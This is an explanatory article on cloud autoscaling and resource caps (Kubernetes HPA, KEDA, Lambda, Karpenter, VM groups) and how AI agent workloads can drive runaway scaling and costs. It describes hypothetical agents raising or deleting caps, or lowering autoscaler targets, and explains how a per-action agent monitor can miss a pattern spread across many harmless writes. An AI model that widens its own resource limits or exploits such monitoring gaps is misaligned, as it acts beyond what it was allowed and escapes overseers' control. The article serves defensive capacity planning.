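# Autoscaling and serverless concurrency: how AI agent workloads outgrow their resource caps

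## What autoscalers and resource caps are, and where an agent meets them

An autoscaler is a controller that adds or removes computing capacity based on a measured signal, such as processor use, queue length or the number of incoming requests. Shops, payment services and games companies use autoscalers because their traffic varies through the day, and they don't want to pay overnight for machines they need only in the evening. A resource cap limits how far capacity can grow. It may be a number in the autoscaler's settings, a quota (a provider's limit on how much of a resource one account or project may use) or a spending limit.

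Autoscalers and caps are older than AI agents, which are language-model systems that act through tools, for instance by running code, calling services or changing cloud settings. An agent can add capacity without requesting it. Suppose a company keeps a queue of documents to process, and an autoscaler starts one machine for every 50 documents waiting. If an employee starts 100 machines by hand, the account's log shows the employee's name and the number 100, and in many firms a colleague has to approve the request first. If an agent adds 5,000 documents to the queue, the autoscaler starts 100 machines shortly afterwards under a separate identity. The agent's own record shows 5,000 small, routine writes, and the agent may not even have permission to start a machine.

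### Scaling out, scaling up and paying by use

A program can get more capacity in two ways. Scaling up, or vertical scaling, gives the existing copy more memory and processor power, often on a bigger machine. Scaling out, or horizontal scaling, starts more copies of the program and divides the work among them. Scaling up is limited by the largest machine the provider rents, and switching machines may interrupt the service. Scaling out requires a program whose copies can work side by side, but going from 3 copies to 300 just repeats the same operation, so it is easy to automate and has no obvious stopping point.

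Clouds made it easy to start scaling out. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes rapid elasticity as capacity that grows and shrinks with demand, sometimes automatically, and that to the customer will "often appear to be unlimited". The definition also includes "measured service", meaning that the provider's systems meter what customers use.

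Cloud providers charge mostly by use: per second or hour of a machine, per request, or per gigabyte. If customers can take 100 machines for twenty minutes and then hand them back, a flat monthly fee would overcharge one who does so once a year and lose money on one who does it all day. Charging by use can make mistakes more expensive. A runaway program on a company's own server slows everything down but can't use more than the existing hardware, whereas a cloud autoscaler keeps giving it more, and the company may not find out until the invoice arrives.

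Automatic scaling happens at three layers, and the top layer changes the number of copies of a program. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, runs each copy in a pod, its smallest unit for running a program. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes a control loop that, every 15 seconds by default, compares a metric with a target and changes the number of copies, or replicas, in proportion to the gap. The metric can be processor use, memory use or any other figure the operator supplies, including one from outside the cluster.

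Kubernetes pods run on machines called nodes. When the existing nodes have no room for another pod, a node autoscaler can rent another machine. Clouds also scale machines directly in managed instance groups, which are sets of identical virtual machines that the provider creates and replaces as a unit. If the provider charges for nodes, an extra pod costs nothing until it requires another node.

With serverless functions, the customer uploads code and the provider runs it on machines the customer doesn't see. Lambda, the serverless service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), sets up a separate instance of the function's environment for each request in progress, according to AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling*. The number of instances therefore follows concurrency, the number of requests the function is handling at once. Concurrency depends on how fast requests arrive and how long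 each one takes.

### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for settings that do quite different things. Four kinds come up again and again with autoscalers:

- A limit on an amount held at one time. By default AWS allows an account 1,000 concurrent Lambda executions in each region, across all its functions. The maximum-replica setting, the largest number of copies that an autoscaler may create for one workload, is of the same kind.
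- A limit on a rate. Lambda also holds an account to ten times its concurrency limit in requests per second, which comes to 10,000 a second at the default.
- A limit on total spending, or spending cap. A company sets $1,000 a month for a project, and the provider stops the service when the bill reaches that sum.
- A budget alert, which limits nothing. The company enters the same $1,000 as a budget and receives an e-mail at $500. The machines go on running.

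A short function can stay within Lambda's concurrency limit and still exceed its limit on requests per second. AWS gives the example of a function that takes 50 milliseconds and receives 20,000 requests a second. Only 1,000 of those requests are in progress at any moment, which is exactly the concurrency limit. But Lambda handles no more than 10,000 requests a second, so it throttles the function, refusing or delaying the requests above that limit.

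Neither an autoscaler's maximum nor a rate limit caps the total bill. At an invented price of $2 an hour per machine, an autoscaler that stays at its maximum of 100 machines costs $200 an hour, $4,800 a day and $33,600 a week without exceeding its setting. A rate limit of 10,000 requests a second allows 864 million requests a day. These limits cap the rate of spending, so something else has to limit how long it continues.

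With a budget alert, that job falls to whoever reads the email. If the 100 machines start at six on a Friday evening, the $500 alert goes out two and a half hours later, and by nine on Monday morning the bill is $12,600. The spending cap would end the run at eleven on Friday night if the provider's billing kept pace with actual use, which is a large assumption. It would also stop everything else running in the project.

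That side effect gives operators a reason to set caps high or leave them off. AWS illustrates the trade-off with reserved concurrency, a Lambda setting that both guarantees a function a number of concurrent instances and limits it to that number. In its example, an account with the default limit of 1,000 concurrent instances reserves 400 for each of two important functions, leaving 200 for all the others to share. When one of the important functions reaches 400, Lambda throttles it even if capacity elsewhere in the account is idle, and customers may get errors. However, a function without a reservation can use up the whole shared pool, so a runaway in an unimportant function can take down important ones that have no reservation. AWS says that a function with reserved concurrency "can't scale out of control", and it charges nothing for the setting.

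Another weakness of quotas as caps is that some can rise automatically. Quota auto-adjustment requests a higher quota when use nears the current one, so a runaway workload can raise its own limit.

### Three ways an agent meets an autoscaler

An agent can produce the load that a service's autoscaler responds to, by sending requests, writing messages or starting test traffic. The 5,000 queue messages were one example. Another is an agent that calls a Lambda function 500 times in parallel to finish a job sooner. Lambda runs up to 500 instances while the calls overlap, though the agent has only called a function. The service may well belong to another team or company, in which case its owner pays for the extra capacity and a quota on the agent's own account does not limit it.

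Agents can also be what scales, when a company runs many of them like copies of a web server and adds more as work increases. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes one such system, which the company uses to classify e-mail. By its own count, its production workers completed that many investigations a day between 29 September and 28 October 2026, or nearly one a second. The number running at once depends on how long each investigation takes. At five minutes each, it would be about 270.

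Several copies of the same e-mail often arrive for different recipients, and the platform lets later requests reuse a finished investigation. Between 30 August and 28 October the workers recorded about 1.04 million of these duplicate starts, roughly 17,000 a day. If each had triggered a new run, the same mail would have produced a little over a fifth more load. Abnormal AI names the language model as the bottleneck and warns that extra workers cannot overcome the model's rate limit. A company that autoscales such workers on queue length could end up paying for extra machines that mostly wait for the model.

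An agent can also hold credentials that change the scaling settings. Engineers grant these because an agent that deploys software or repairs a struggling service needs to adjust the service's capacity. In Kubernetes, anyone with the right permission can edit the pod autoscaler, and each scalable workload has a "scale" interface through which a program can set the number of replicas directly. If an agent lowers the autoscaler's target for average processor use from 60 to 30 percent, the autoscaler will run roughly twice as many replicas for the same traffic, up to its maximum.

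Deleting a resource cap can greatly raise a workload's limit. For example, a Lambda function might have a reserved concurrency of 50 in an account with the default limit of 1,000 and no other reservations. If an agent removes that setting, perhaps while tidying a configuration file, the function can draw on the whole shared pool of 1,000. The higher limit has no effect until traffic arrives, possibly weeks later, and by then the deletion is an old entry in the log.

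The right cap depends on which of the three positions the agent is in. A maximum-replica setting works against agents that send traffic and agents that run inside the copies, provided that none of them can edit it. It offers little protection against an agent with rights over the autoscaler, because that agent can raise it. The account then needs a limit that the agent has no permission to change, such as a quota controlled by another team. An agent can also be in more than one position. For example, an agent that runs in a pod and writes to the queue that feeds its own pods creates the load and is part of the workload that grows with it.

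### How many agents run at once

Most agents use little computing capacity of their own outside the model, but organisations now run so many that small mistakes add up. Few organisations publish a count. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as the most-used internal platform, which suggests that the company-wide total is higher. The count is Anthropic's own, and an AI laboratory surely uses agents more heavily than most firms.

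If each of those 30,000 agents had a single Lambda request in progress, together they would need thirty times the 1,000 concurrent executions that an account gets by default in a region. An organisation that runs that many agents has to raise its quotas to get ordinary work done, and each increase also lets a runaway workload grow larger.

Anthropic passes every action its agents take through a monitor before it takes effect, Soni reported. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or just over 21,000. Mint adds that a separate system reviews agents' activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. Checking single actions is a sensible defence against an agent that deletes a database. It suits the queue example less well, because each of the 5,000 writes is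 harmless on its own, and the autoscaler creates the 100 machines, which a monitor of agents has no reason to inspect. A review of whole transcripts is more likely to catch the pattern, but it happens afterwards, and Lambda can add up to 1,000 instances to a function every ten seconds.

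## How the Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler turns a metric into replicas

An engineer attaches the Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) to one workload, usually a Deployment, which keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. The engineer gives the HPA a metric to follow, a target for that metric, and the lowest and highest number of replicas it may set. The HPA then calculates the number of replicas with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. This arithmetic explains why one careless change by an agent adds a few pods and another adds a hundred.

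### One control cycle

In each 15-second cycle the HPA applies the formula in the Kubernetes guide:

desired replicas = ceil(current replicas × current metric ÷ target metric)

"Ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. If 10 pods average 90 percent processor use against a target of 60 percent, the result is 10 × 90 ÷ 60 = 15 pods. If they average 30 percent, the result is 5.

These are percentages of the pod's request, the processor capacity that an engineer asks Kubernetes to reserve for each copy. A pod that requests half a core and uses 0.4 of a core is at 80 percent. Pods may use more than they request, so the average can go well above 100 percent. If a container in the pod has no request, the percentage is undefined and the HPA takes no action on that metric.

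By default, the HPA does not change the replica count when the metric is within 10 percent of its target. With a target of 60 percent, for example, it does not scale between 54 and 66 percent. Kubernetes (2025) describes this tolerance as too coarse for large deployments, where 10 percent can mean tens of pods. Since version 1.33, engineers have been able to set a different tolerance for each autoscaler.

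An HPA that follows several metrics calculates a replica count for each and uses the highest. Suppose processor use gives 10 replicas and an agent adds a second metric, network packets per second. The workload goes to 40 replicas if the new metric gives 40, but stays at 10 if it gives 3. Adding a metric therefore never lowers the count, which can surprise anyone who adds one as a safeguard. If the HPA can't read one of its metrics, it won't remove pods, but it still adds them when any metric it can read gives a higher count.

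Two more settings control how quickly the HPA acts on the result. Scaling policies limit how many pods it may add or remove in a given period. A stabilisation window makes it compare its latest result with earlier ones before scaling. The defaults below come from the guide for version 1.36 and from Kubernetes' *Autoscaling*, the reference for the HPA's settings.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Time between cycles | 15 seconds |
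| Tolerance | 10 percent above or below the target |
| Metric, if the engineer names none | average processor use, with a target of 80 percent |
| minReplicas, the lowest count | 1 |
| maxReplicas, the highest count | no default; the engineer must supply it |
| Most pods added in 15 seconds | 4, or as many as are already running, whichever is more |
| Stabilisation window for adding pods | none |
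| Most pods removed in 15 seconds | all those above the minimum |
| Stabilisation window for removing pods | 5 minutes |

*Autoscaling* gives the period for adding pods as 60 seconds in one line and 15 seconds in another on the same page. The configuration in the guide also gives 15 seconds.

With these defaults, the HPA responds to a rise in the metric at its next cycle but delays removing pods after a fall. It uses the highest replica count it calculated in the past five minutes, so a burst that takes a workload to 100 pods for a single cycle keeps all 100 running for about five minutes more. The delay keeps the HPA from deleting pods that it would have to recreate moments later, but attackers can exploit it by sending load in bursts.

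### A small change to the target

Suppose a service has a steady load of 4 cores and each pod requests 0.5 core. With a target of 80 percent, each pod should use 0.4 core, so the HPA runs 10 pods, which together request 5 cores. An agent then lowers the target to 20 percent because it has to make the service respond faster. Each pod should now use 0.1 core, so the count rises to 40. The default policy lets the count double every 15 seconds, so it goes from 10 to 20 to 40 in two cycles.

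The 40 pods request 20 cores in total, although the work still takes 4. Kubernetes places pods on nodes based on the CPU they request, not the CPU they use, so the extra 15 cores requested may mean renting more nodes.

If the agent halves the request instead, each pod requests 0.25 core and has a target usage of 0.2, so the HPA runs 20 pods. The number of replicas doubles, but together they still request 5 cores. In general, the replica count is the load divided by (request × target), and the total request is the load divided by the target.

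| Request per pod | Target | Replicas | Cores requested | Memory requested, at 1 GB per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 core | 80 percent | 10 | 5 | 10 GB |
| 0.5 core | 20 percent | 40 | 20 | 40 GB |
| 0.25 core | 80 percent | 20 | 5 | 20 GB |
| 0.05 core | 80 percent | 100 | 5 | 100 GB |

The last column shows an easily missed increase in reserved memory. Pods request memory separately from processor time, so lowering one request doesn't change the other. If an agent cuts each pod's processor request to a tenth to save money but leaves the memory request alone, it ends up with ten times as many pods and ten times as much reserved memory. The total processor request, which is probably the figure the agent checks afterwards, stays the same.

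### Loads that settle and loads that climb

In the first example the count stopped at 40 because the pods share a fixed load. Doubling the number of pods halves the usage of each, so the formula gives the same answer from any starting point. Ten pods at 80 percent give 10 × 80 ÷ 20 = 40, and twenty pods at 40 percent give 20 × 40 ÷ 20 = 40. Kubernetes states that "metrics used must decrease as the pod count is increased". The HPA applies the formula without checking whether a metric does this.

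Kubernetes' *HorizontalPodAutoscaler Walkthrough* demonstrates a load that settles. It sets up a small web server with a request of 0.2 core, a target of 50 percent processor use and a range of 1 to 10 replicas. A single client then calls the server in an endless loop, pausing a hundredth of a second between calls. In the sample output, processor use reaches 305 percent of the request and the count goes from 1 to 7, because 305 ÷ 50 is 6.1, rounded up. The server's limit of 0.5 core should have held use to 250 percent, so the figures are best taken as an illustration. The count levels off because the pods share one client's calls. After the client stops, the HPA returns the count to 1 within a few minutes. An agent that started the same loop to test a service and never ended it would leave about six extra pods running until someone noticed.

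A busy loop inside the pods is much worse. Suppose an agent deploys a change with a bug that makes every pod spin, using 100 percent of its request however little work arrives, while the target is 50 percent. An added pod takes no load off the others and spins as well. The average stays at 100 percent and the formula doubles the count at every cycle:

4 → 8 → 16 → 32 → 64 → 100

The last step would have been 128 replicas, but maxReplicas is 100 in this example. The five cycles take at most 75 seconds. The replica count would rise no faster if the pods used 300 percent of their request, because from 4 pods upwards the default policy lets the count at most double every 15 seconds.

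Pod startup time slows the climb. When the HPA is about to add pods, it counts any pod that isn't ready yet as using 0 percent. Once 4 spinning pods have become 8 and the new ones are still starting, the average is exactly 50 percent, which is the target, so the HPA adds no more pods yet. Each further doubling has to wait for the new pods to start and report a reading. If pods take a minute to start, the count takes perhaps five or six minutes to reach 100. Pods waiting for a node also count as zero, so when the nodes are full, the count stops at roughly twice what they can hold, unless a node autoscaler adds machines.

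Many programs lie between these two cases, because each copy does some work of its own besides its share of the traffic. Let L be the shared load in cores, f the fixed use of each pod, and t the use per pod that matches the target. With n pods, each uses f + L ÷ n. The count balances where this equals t, which gives

n = L ÷ (t − f)

With a shared load of 4 cores, a request of 0.5 core per pod and a target of 50 percent, t is 0.25 core and the load balances at 16 pods if the pods have no fixed use. If each pod also uses a fixed 0.1 core, the balance is 27 pods, and at 0.2 core it is 80. Because of the tolerance, an autoscaler starting from 16 pods stops earlier, at 23 and 55 pods. Once the fixed use reaches 0.275 core, which is the target plus the tolerance, no number of pods is enough and the autoscaler adds pods until it reaches the maximum.

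So a small background task can add many pods. Suppose an agent adds a task that repeatedly re-indexes a folder and uses 0.2 core in every pod. The service goes from 16 pods to 55, and the cores it requests go from 8 to 27.5, with no change in customer traffic. By default, the HPA adds up the use of all the containers in a pod, so engineers can avoid this problem by putting the task in a separate container and configuring the HPA to track only the web server's container.

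Memory often fails the condition too. Many programs hold on to the memory they have taken, for example for a cache, and adding a pod doesn't shrink the caches of the others. If every pod fills its cache to 90 percent of its memory request and the target is 60 percent, the count grows by half each time the new pods fill up, from 4 to 6, 9, 14, 21, 32, 48, 72 and then the maximum of 100. The count grows more slowly than with the busy loop because a cache takes time to fill, but it doesn't fall when the traffic goes away, because the caches stay full and keep the metric high.

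A queue is a shared load as long as the workers only take tasks out of it, but some workers also add tasks. A research agent, for instance, may turn one question into several follow-up questions and queue each of them. If each finished task adds one new task on average, the backlog stays level no matter how many pods the HPA adds. If each adds two, every extra pod makes the backlog grow faster.

### Scaling on queue length

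Queue length is a common choice of external metric, the Kubernetes term for a metric from outside the cluster. The Kubernetes walkthrough configures one worker per 30 outstanding tasks. It uses an AverageValue target, which divides the metric by the current number of pods before comparing it with the target. The current pod count cancels out of the formula, so the desired number of replicas is the queue length divided by 30, rounded up.

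KEDA, a Kubernetes add-on, works the same way. The user specifies a workload and the queue or other trigger that should scale it, and KEDA creates an HPA for the workload and supplies the metric values. KEDA's *ScaledObject specification* gives the example of a queue with 20 messages and a target of 5 per pod, which results in 4 replicas whether 3 or 30 are running.

An agent that writes to such a queue directly sets the replica count, at one pod for every 30 messages, so the 5,000 documents in the earlier example would produce 167 pods. Pod start-up time doesn't slow scaling as it does in a busy loop, because the full backlog counts whether or not the new pods are ready. Only the default scaling policy briefly limits the count, which rises from 1 pod to 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and then 167 in less than two minutes.

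The formula counts tasks but doesn't account for how long they take. If each of the 5,000 tasks takes a tenth of a second, a single pod could clear the queue in a little over eight minutes. The HPA still starts dozens of pods, which empty the queue within a minute or two and then stay for the five-minute window. If each task takes an hour, the backlog is 5,000 hours of work, and 167 pods may be a sensible number. An agent that splits a job into many tiny tasks, which is often good practice, gets more pods than one that queues the same work in large pieces.

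Engineers can choose another type of target, called Value, with which the HPA compares the whole metric with the target and multiplies the current pod count by the ratio. In KEDA's example, the metric is the average time that messages wait. If 3 pods are running, the target is 5 milliseconds and the current wait is 20 milliseconds, the HPA scales to 3 × 20 ÷ 5 = 12 pods. This is reasonable for waiting time, which falls quickly when there are more workers, but it is a poor fit for a backlog.

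Kubernetes (2026) uses Value for a queue in its announcement of a version 1.37 feature. The sample configuration has a target of 30 and a maximum of 10 replicas, which the text describes as one replica for every 30 queued tasks. Under the published formula, that holds only while one replica is running. Suppose a backlog stays at 90 because tasks arrive as fast as the workers finish them. One running replica gives 3, three give 9, and nine give 27, so the workload reaches its maximum of 10 for a backlog meant for three workers. AverageValue would give 3 every time. The difference hardly matters when the workers clear the queue quickly, but if an agent copies the sample into a busy system and raises the maximum to 200, a steady backlog of 90 could scale the workload to 200 replicas.

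The new feature, which is in beta and on by default, lets the HPA reduce a workload to zero pods and start it again without an add-on. Processor use can't trigger the restart because there are no pods to measure, but queue length can still be measured. KEDA, which already offered scaling to zero, checks the queue every 30 seconds while the count is zero and returns the workload to zero five minutes after the last activity. According to Kubernetes, the savings are largest where each pod reserves expensive hardware such as GPUs, the processors that run AI models. A stray message from an agent also costs most there, since it can start a GPU pod for an idle workload and keep it running for at least five minutes.

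A count of zero can also mean that an operator has paused the workload. Setting the replicas to zero by hand stops the HPA from adjusting them until someone sets the count again, so it is a quick way to halt a runaway workload. Version 1.37 keeps this behaviour by recording whether the HPA or a person brought the count to zero, and the HPA restarts only the workloads that it scaled down itself. The pause is easy to undo by accident, because many teams keep a Deployment's settings in a file. If the file includes a replica count, anyone who reapplies it, including an agent, ends the pause. Kubernetes recommends leaving the count out of the file when an HPA manages the workload.

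When an HPA uses queue length as an external metric, engineers select the queue by its labels. If several queues match, the HPA uses the sum of their lengths. If an agent creates a test queue with the same labels as the production queue, its test messages can add pods to the production service.

Failed readings can then keep the replica count high. KEDA lets an engineer set a fallback number of replicas to run after several readings in a row fail, and one option keeps the current count if it is higher than the fallback. With that option, a workload that a flood of messages has driven to 100 pods stays at 100 while KEDA can't read the queue's length, even if the messages are gone.

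### What maxReplicas stops

When the metric doesn't fall as pods are added, or when an agent controls the metric through a queue, maxReplicas is the only HPA setting that limits the replica count. The tolerance doesn't prevent scaling when the metric is at twice its target, and scaling policies change only how fast the count rises.

Limiting the scale-up rate still helps, because a slow runaway gives people time to notice. With a single policy of 4 pods per minute, the climb from 4 to 100 pods takes 24 minutes instead of 75 seconds. At 4 pods per half hour, the longest period the HPA accepts, it takes 12 hours. That would be far too slow for a shop on a sale day but fine for overnight batch work. The new policy has to replace the two default ones, because the HPA uses whichever policy allows the largest change unless the engineer sets the selectPolicy field to Min.

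Few teams will have chosen the default scale-up speed deliberately. *KEP-853*, the Kubernetes design proposal for these policies, includes an example for users who want to scale up as fast as possible, which multiplies the pod count by ten each minute, from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000. On paper, the current defaults are about as fast, going from 1 pod to 1,000 in nine cycles, or a little over two minutes.

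The size of a runaway therefore depends on the maximum replica count, which someone may have set years earlier. Plain Kubernetes requires the user to set a maximum, while KEDA defaults to 100. At 30 documents per pod, the 5,000 documents call for 167 pods. A maximum of 1,000 allows all of them, KEDA's default allows 100, and the maximum of 10 in the Kubernetes examples allows 10. A maximum set well above the needs of the busiest day on record has little effect in normal operation and still allows most of a runaway.

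When the maximum limits the replica count, the HPA reports a condition called ScalingLimited. The Kubernetes walkthrough describes this condition as a sign that the user may want to change the limit, so an agent repairing a slow service could respond by raising it.

Even when the HPA's maximum holds, it limits only the number of pods in one workload, not their size. With a queue target, the pod count doesn't depend on how much each pod requests. A hundred workers that request 0.5 core each reserve 50 cores. If an agent raises the request to 8 cores because one job ran slowly, the same hundred workers reserve 800 cores, with no change to the HPA's settings. If each worker needs a GPU, a maximum of 100 pods allows up to 100 GPUs.

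Each HPA's maximum applies only to its own workload, and the HPA has no shared limit across workloads. Suppose an agent tests 20 versions of a service by deploying a full copy of each, with its own HPA and a maximum of 100 replicas. If test traffic drives every copy to its maximum, the cluster has 2,000 pods to run even though every HPA is within its limit. A chain of services has the same effect on a smaller scale. When each request passes through three services, a single surge in requests can push all three to their maximums.

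A group of similar workloads can therefore reserve at most the number of autoscalers × maxReplicas × each pod's request. For the 20 test copies, that is 1,000 cores at 0.5 core per pod, or 16,000 cores at 8 cores per pod if the cluster can get enough machines.

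## How node and virtual-machine autoscalers supply the machines

A cluster depends on its node autoscaler to get enough machines for all those pods. Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling* covers two autoscalers. Cluster Autoscaler adds machines to groups that an operator has set up in advance, while Karpenter chooses the type of each machine itself. Both respond to pods that have nowhere to run, and both go by the processor and memory capacity that pods request, not by how busy the machines are.

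A node autoscaler adds machines for waiting pods within minutes, up to any limit the operator has set. Without one, the workload can't grow beyond the cluster's existing capacity.

### From a waiting pod to a new machine

Suppose the HPA raises a workload from 40 pods to 100 and the existing nodes have room for only 60. With Cluster Autoscaler, the other 40 get machines as follows:

1. The scheduler, the part of Kubernetes that assigns pods to nodes, finds no node with enough unreserved capacity and leaves the 40 pods pending.
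2. Cluster Autoscaler checks for pending pods every few seconds. It simulates adding a machine to each of its node groups and rules out groups whose machines couldn't host the pods.
3. It picks one of the remaining groups. On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, it tries to pick the cheapest.
4. It raises the size of that group, up to the group's maximum, and the cloud provider starts the machines.
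5. Each machine joins the cluster as a node, and the scheduler places pending pods on it.

GKE creates the machines in parallel, according to Google Cloud's *About GKE cluster autoscaling*, so creating 50 should take little longer than creating one. Cast AI, which sells tools for cutting Kubernetes costs, says a new node takes three to four minutes with Cluster Autoscaler and 60 to 90 seconds with Karpenter.

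If the account's quota runs out at step 4, the pods stay pending while GKE retries after five minutes, then at intervals that grow to 30 minutes. If someone raises the quota an hour later for an unrelated project, the next retry can use the added quota for the runaway workload, even though nobody has changed that workload since. Cluster Autoscaler can also keep adding machines to other groups that haven't hit an error.

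Karpenter rents individual machines instead of using node groups. The operator writes one or more node pools, which are sets of rules about the machines Karpenter may create, and Karpenter chooses machines that satisfy both the rules and the pods' requests. Karpenter's *NodePools* recommends keeping the rules loose, since a wider choice of machine types helps Karpenter place pods efficiently.

The two autoscalers can therefore react very differently to the same mistake. Suppose an agent mistypes a pod's processor request as 90 vCPU instead of 9. A vCPU, or virtual processor, is the unit in which clouds sell processor capacity, and Kubernetes counts it as one core. If no node group has machines larger than 16 vCPU, Cluster Autoscaler adds nothing and the pod stays pending, which somebody will probably notice. Karpenter can rent a 96-vCPU machine if the node pool's rules allow one, and the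 pod starts normally.

Karpenter can also switch to more expensive capacity when cheaper capacity runs out, generally within milliseconds. If the node pool allows all three types, it first uses capacity the company has already reserved, then Spot machines (spare capacity that the provider sells cheaply and may take back at short notice), then on-demand machines at full price. A runaway workload that exhausts the Spot supply can therefore continue at the on-demand price.

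One configuration error can make Karpenter add machines indefinitely for a single pod. Some networking software puts a temporary mark, called a taint, on each new node to keep pods away until the network is ready. The operator has to list these taints in the node pool. If one isn't listed, Karpenter starts a machine, detects the taint, treats the pod as unable to run there, and starts another machine, which gets the same taint. An agent could cause this by installing new networking software without updating the node pool, and maxReplicas wouldn't stop it because the number of pods never changes.

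### Limits on nodes, and clusters without them

Cluster Autoscaler keeps each node group between a minimum and maximum size. On GKE, the operator sets these limits for each node pool (Google's name for a node group), and the usual flag for the maximum applies to each zone (a separate data-centre location within a region). In Google's example, a pool with a maximum of 4 nodes per zone can grow to 12 nodes across three zones, and adding a fourth zone would raise that to 16. Since version 1.24, GKE has also had a flag that limits the total across all zones, which is the better choice for a cap.

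Each node pool has its own maximum, so a cluster with five pools capped at 12 nodes each can grow to 60 nodes. An operator who sets high maximums on every pool will run into GKE's limit of 15,000 nodes per cluster or, more likely, the account's quota. At 8 vCPUs each, 15,000 nodes would require a quota of 120,000 vCPUs.

GKE scales some pools of TPUs, Google's AI processors, all at once because their machines work together as one unit. In Google's example, a pool's layout needs 64 nodes, so the autoscaler gives it either 0 nodes or 64, and even one small job starts all 64.

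With a cluster-wide limit, operators don't have to add up the limits of each machine group. Red Hat's OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, lets them set a maximum number of cores and amount of memory for the whole cluster. Red Hat (2026) explains that Cluster Autoscaler compares this limit with allocatable capacity, which is what remains for pods after each machine has set some aside for its own system software. Customers pay for whole machines, so with a limit of 400 cores they can be billed for slightly more than 400.

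Karpenter lets operators limit the total vCPU, memory, GPUs or number of nodes in a node pool, and it stops creating machines in that pool once the pool has passed a limit. If the operator sets no limit, only the cloud provider's quotas apply, and those may rise automatically as use grows. Convox, a hosting platform that uses Karpenter, limits ordinary workload nodes to 100 vCPU in total by default. It calls this setting, *karpenter_cpu_limit*, "a safety limit against runaway scaling". Build machines and any extra node pools have separate limits, so the total for a cluster can be higher.

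Karpenter's limits are also approximate during a surge. It launches many machines in parallel, and its count of what a pool already uses lags slightly, so a fast scale-out can exceed the limit. The size of the overshoot isn't documented. Runaway workloads cause this kind of fast scale-out, so if a pool must never exceed a certain number of vCPUs, its limit needs to be set somewhat lower.

### Groups of virtual machines

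Many services run on virtual machines without Kubernetes. Google Compute Engine scales these machines in managed instance groups, and AWS scales them in Auto Scaling groups. Cluster Autoscaler also uses these groups to supply nodes, but it responds to pending pods, while the groups' own autoscaling responds to measured load. Google warns against turning on both autoscalers for the same group because they conflict.

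A managed instance group can scale on average processor use, the load on a web load balancer, any metric in Google's monitoring service, or a schedule. For each signal, the autoscaler calculates how many machines would bring the load to its target, using proportional scaling much as the HPA does for pods. In an example from Google Cloud's *Understand autoscaler decisions*, a group needs 1.5 more machines to return to a target of 70 percent, so the autoscaler adds 2. If there are several signals, it uses the largest result, as the HPA does. When deciding whether to add machines, it ignores readings from machines that are still starting.

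The autoscaler's recommended size must lie between the group's minimum and maximum. Operators have to set the maximum, because it is a required flag in Google Cloud's *gcloud compute instance-groups managed set-autoscaling* command. Google's description of autoscaling decisions gives no exceptions to the maximum.

Scaling policies change an AWS Auto Scaling group's desired capacity, which is the number of machines the group tries to keep running. AWS's *Target tracking scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* (2025) compares target tracking, the most common kind of policy, to a thermostat. A target tracking policy can follow average processor use, network traffic or requests per machine. AWS rules out total queue length as a metric, for the same reason that it works poorly with the HPA, but says that messages per machine can work. If several policies produce different sizes, the group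 uses the largest.

A maximum size normally cuts off what a policy asks for. In one case from AWS's *Dynamic scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, a group with 2 machines and a maximum of 3 gets an instruction to add 3, and adds 1. But AWS documents several ways in which a group can go over:

- Operators can give machine types weights, so that a large machine counts as more units than a small one. A group with a maximum of 12 units and 10 in use launches a machine worth 6, and ends at 16. The excess can be as large as the largest weight.
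- When the group evens out its machines across zones, it starts new ones before stopping old ones. AWS's *Instance maintenance policy for Auto Scaling group* allows it to exceed its limits by up to 10 percent of the maximum.
- With an optional feature that replaces Spot machines before AWS takes them back, the excess is at most 10 percent of the desired capacity, according to AWS's *Capacity Rebalancing in Auto Scaling to replace at-risk Spot Instances* (2026).
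- Predictive scaling, which adds machines ahead of expected demand, can raise the maximum itself if the operator chooses the IncreaseMaxCapacity option. With a maximum of 40, a forecast of 50 and a 10 percent buffer, the effective maximum is 55.

Rebalancing adds at most 10 machines to a group of 100 equal ones, and only until the replacement finishes. The predictive option matters more because the higher maximum stays in place until someone changes it by hand, according to AWS's *PredictiveScalingConfiguration*. Forecasts come from past use, so a runaway workload that lasts for days could raise the next forecast and, with it, the maximum. AWS's *maxCapacityBreachBehavior* confirms that the option is off by default, and a group that needs a firm cap should keep it off.

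Replacing machines, for example to install a new version, can temporarily enlarge a group. An operator may let the group grow to as much as 200 percent of its desired capacity during the replacement. In AWS's example, a setting of 120 percent takes a group of 100 machines to 120. AWS doesn't say there whether the group's maximum still applies, so a budget based on that maximum should allow for the extra machines.

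### A larger pod request under the same maxReplicas

If an agent raises the request of each of the 100 queue workers in the earlier example from 0.5 to 4 vCPU, the replica count stays at the maxReplicas limit of 100, but the total request rises from 50 to 400 vCPU.

The bill grows by more than that suggests, because pods have to fit on whole machines. The table assumes that system software takes half a vCPU on every machine and that capacity costs a round 5 cents per vCPU per hour. Real list prices vary by machine type and region.

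| Machine size | 100 pods at 0.5 vCPU | Cost per hour | 100 pods at 4 vCPU | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 vCPU | 7 machines | $2.80 | 100 machines | $40.00 |
| 16 vCPU | 4 machines | $3.20 | 34 machines | $27.20 |
| 96 vCPU | 1 machine | $4.80 | 5 machines | $24.00 |

On 8-vCPU machines, raising the request eightfold, from 0.5 to 4 vCPU, multiplies the cost by 14. Each machine has only 7.5 vCPU free, so it fits one 4-vCPU pod and nearly half of it sits idle. If the agent had requested 3.75 vCPU, two pods would have fit on each machine and the cost would have halved to $20 an hour. From 6 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday, the 4-vCPU version costs $2,520 and the original costs $176. If the jobs never use more than half a vCPU, the extra money pays for CPU they don't use.

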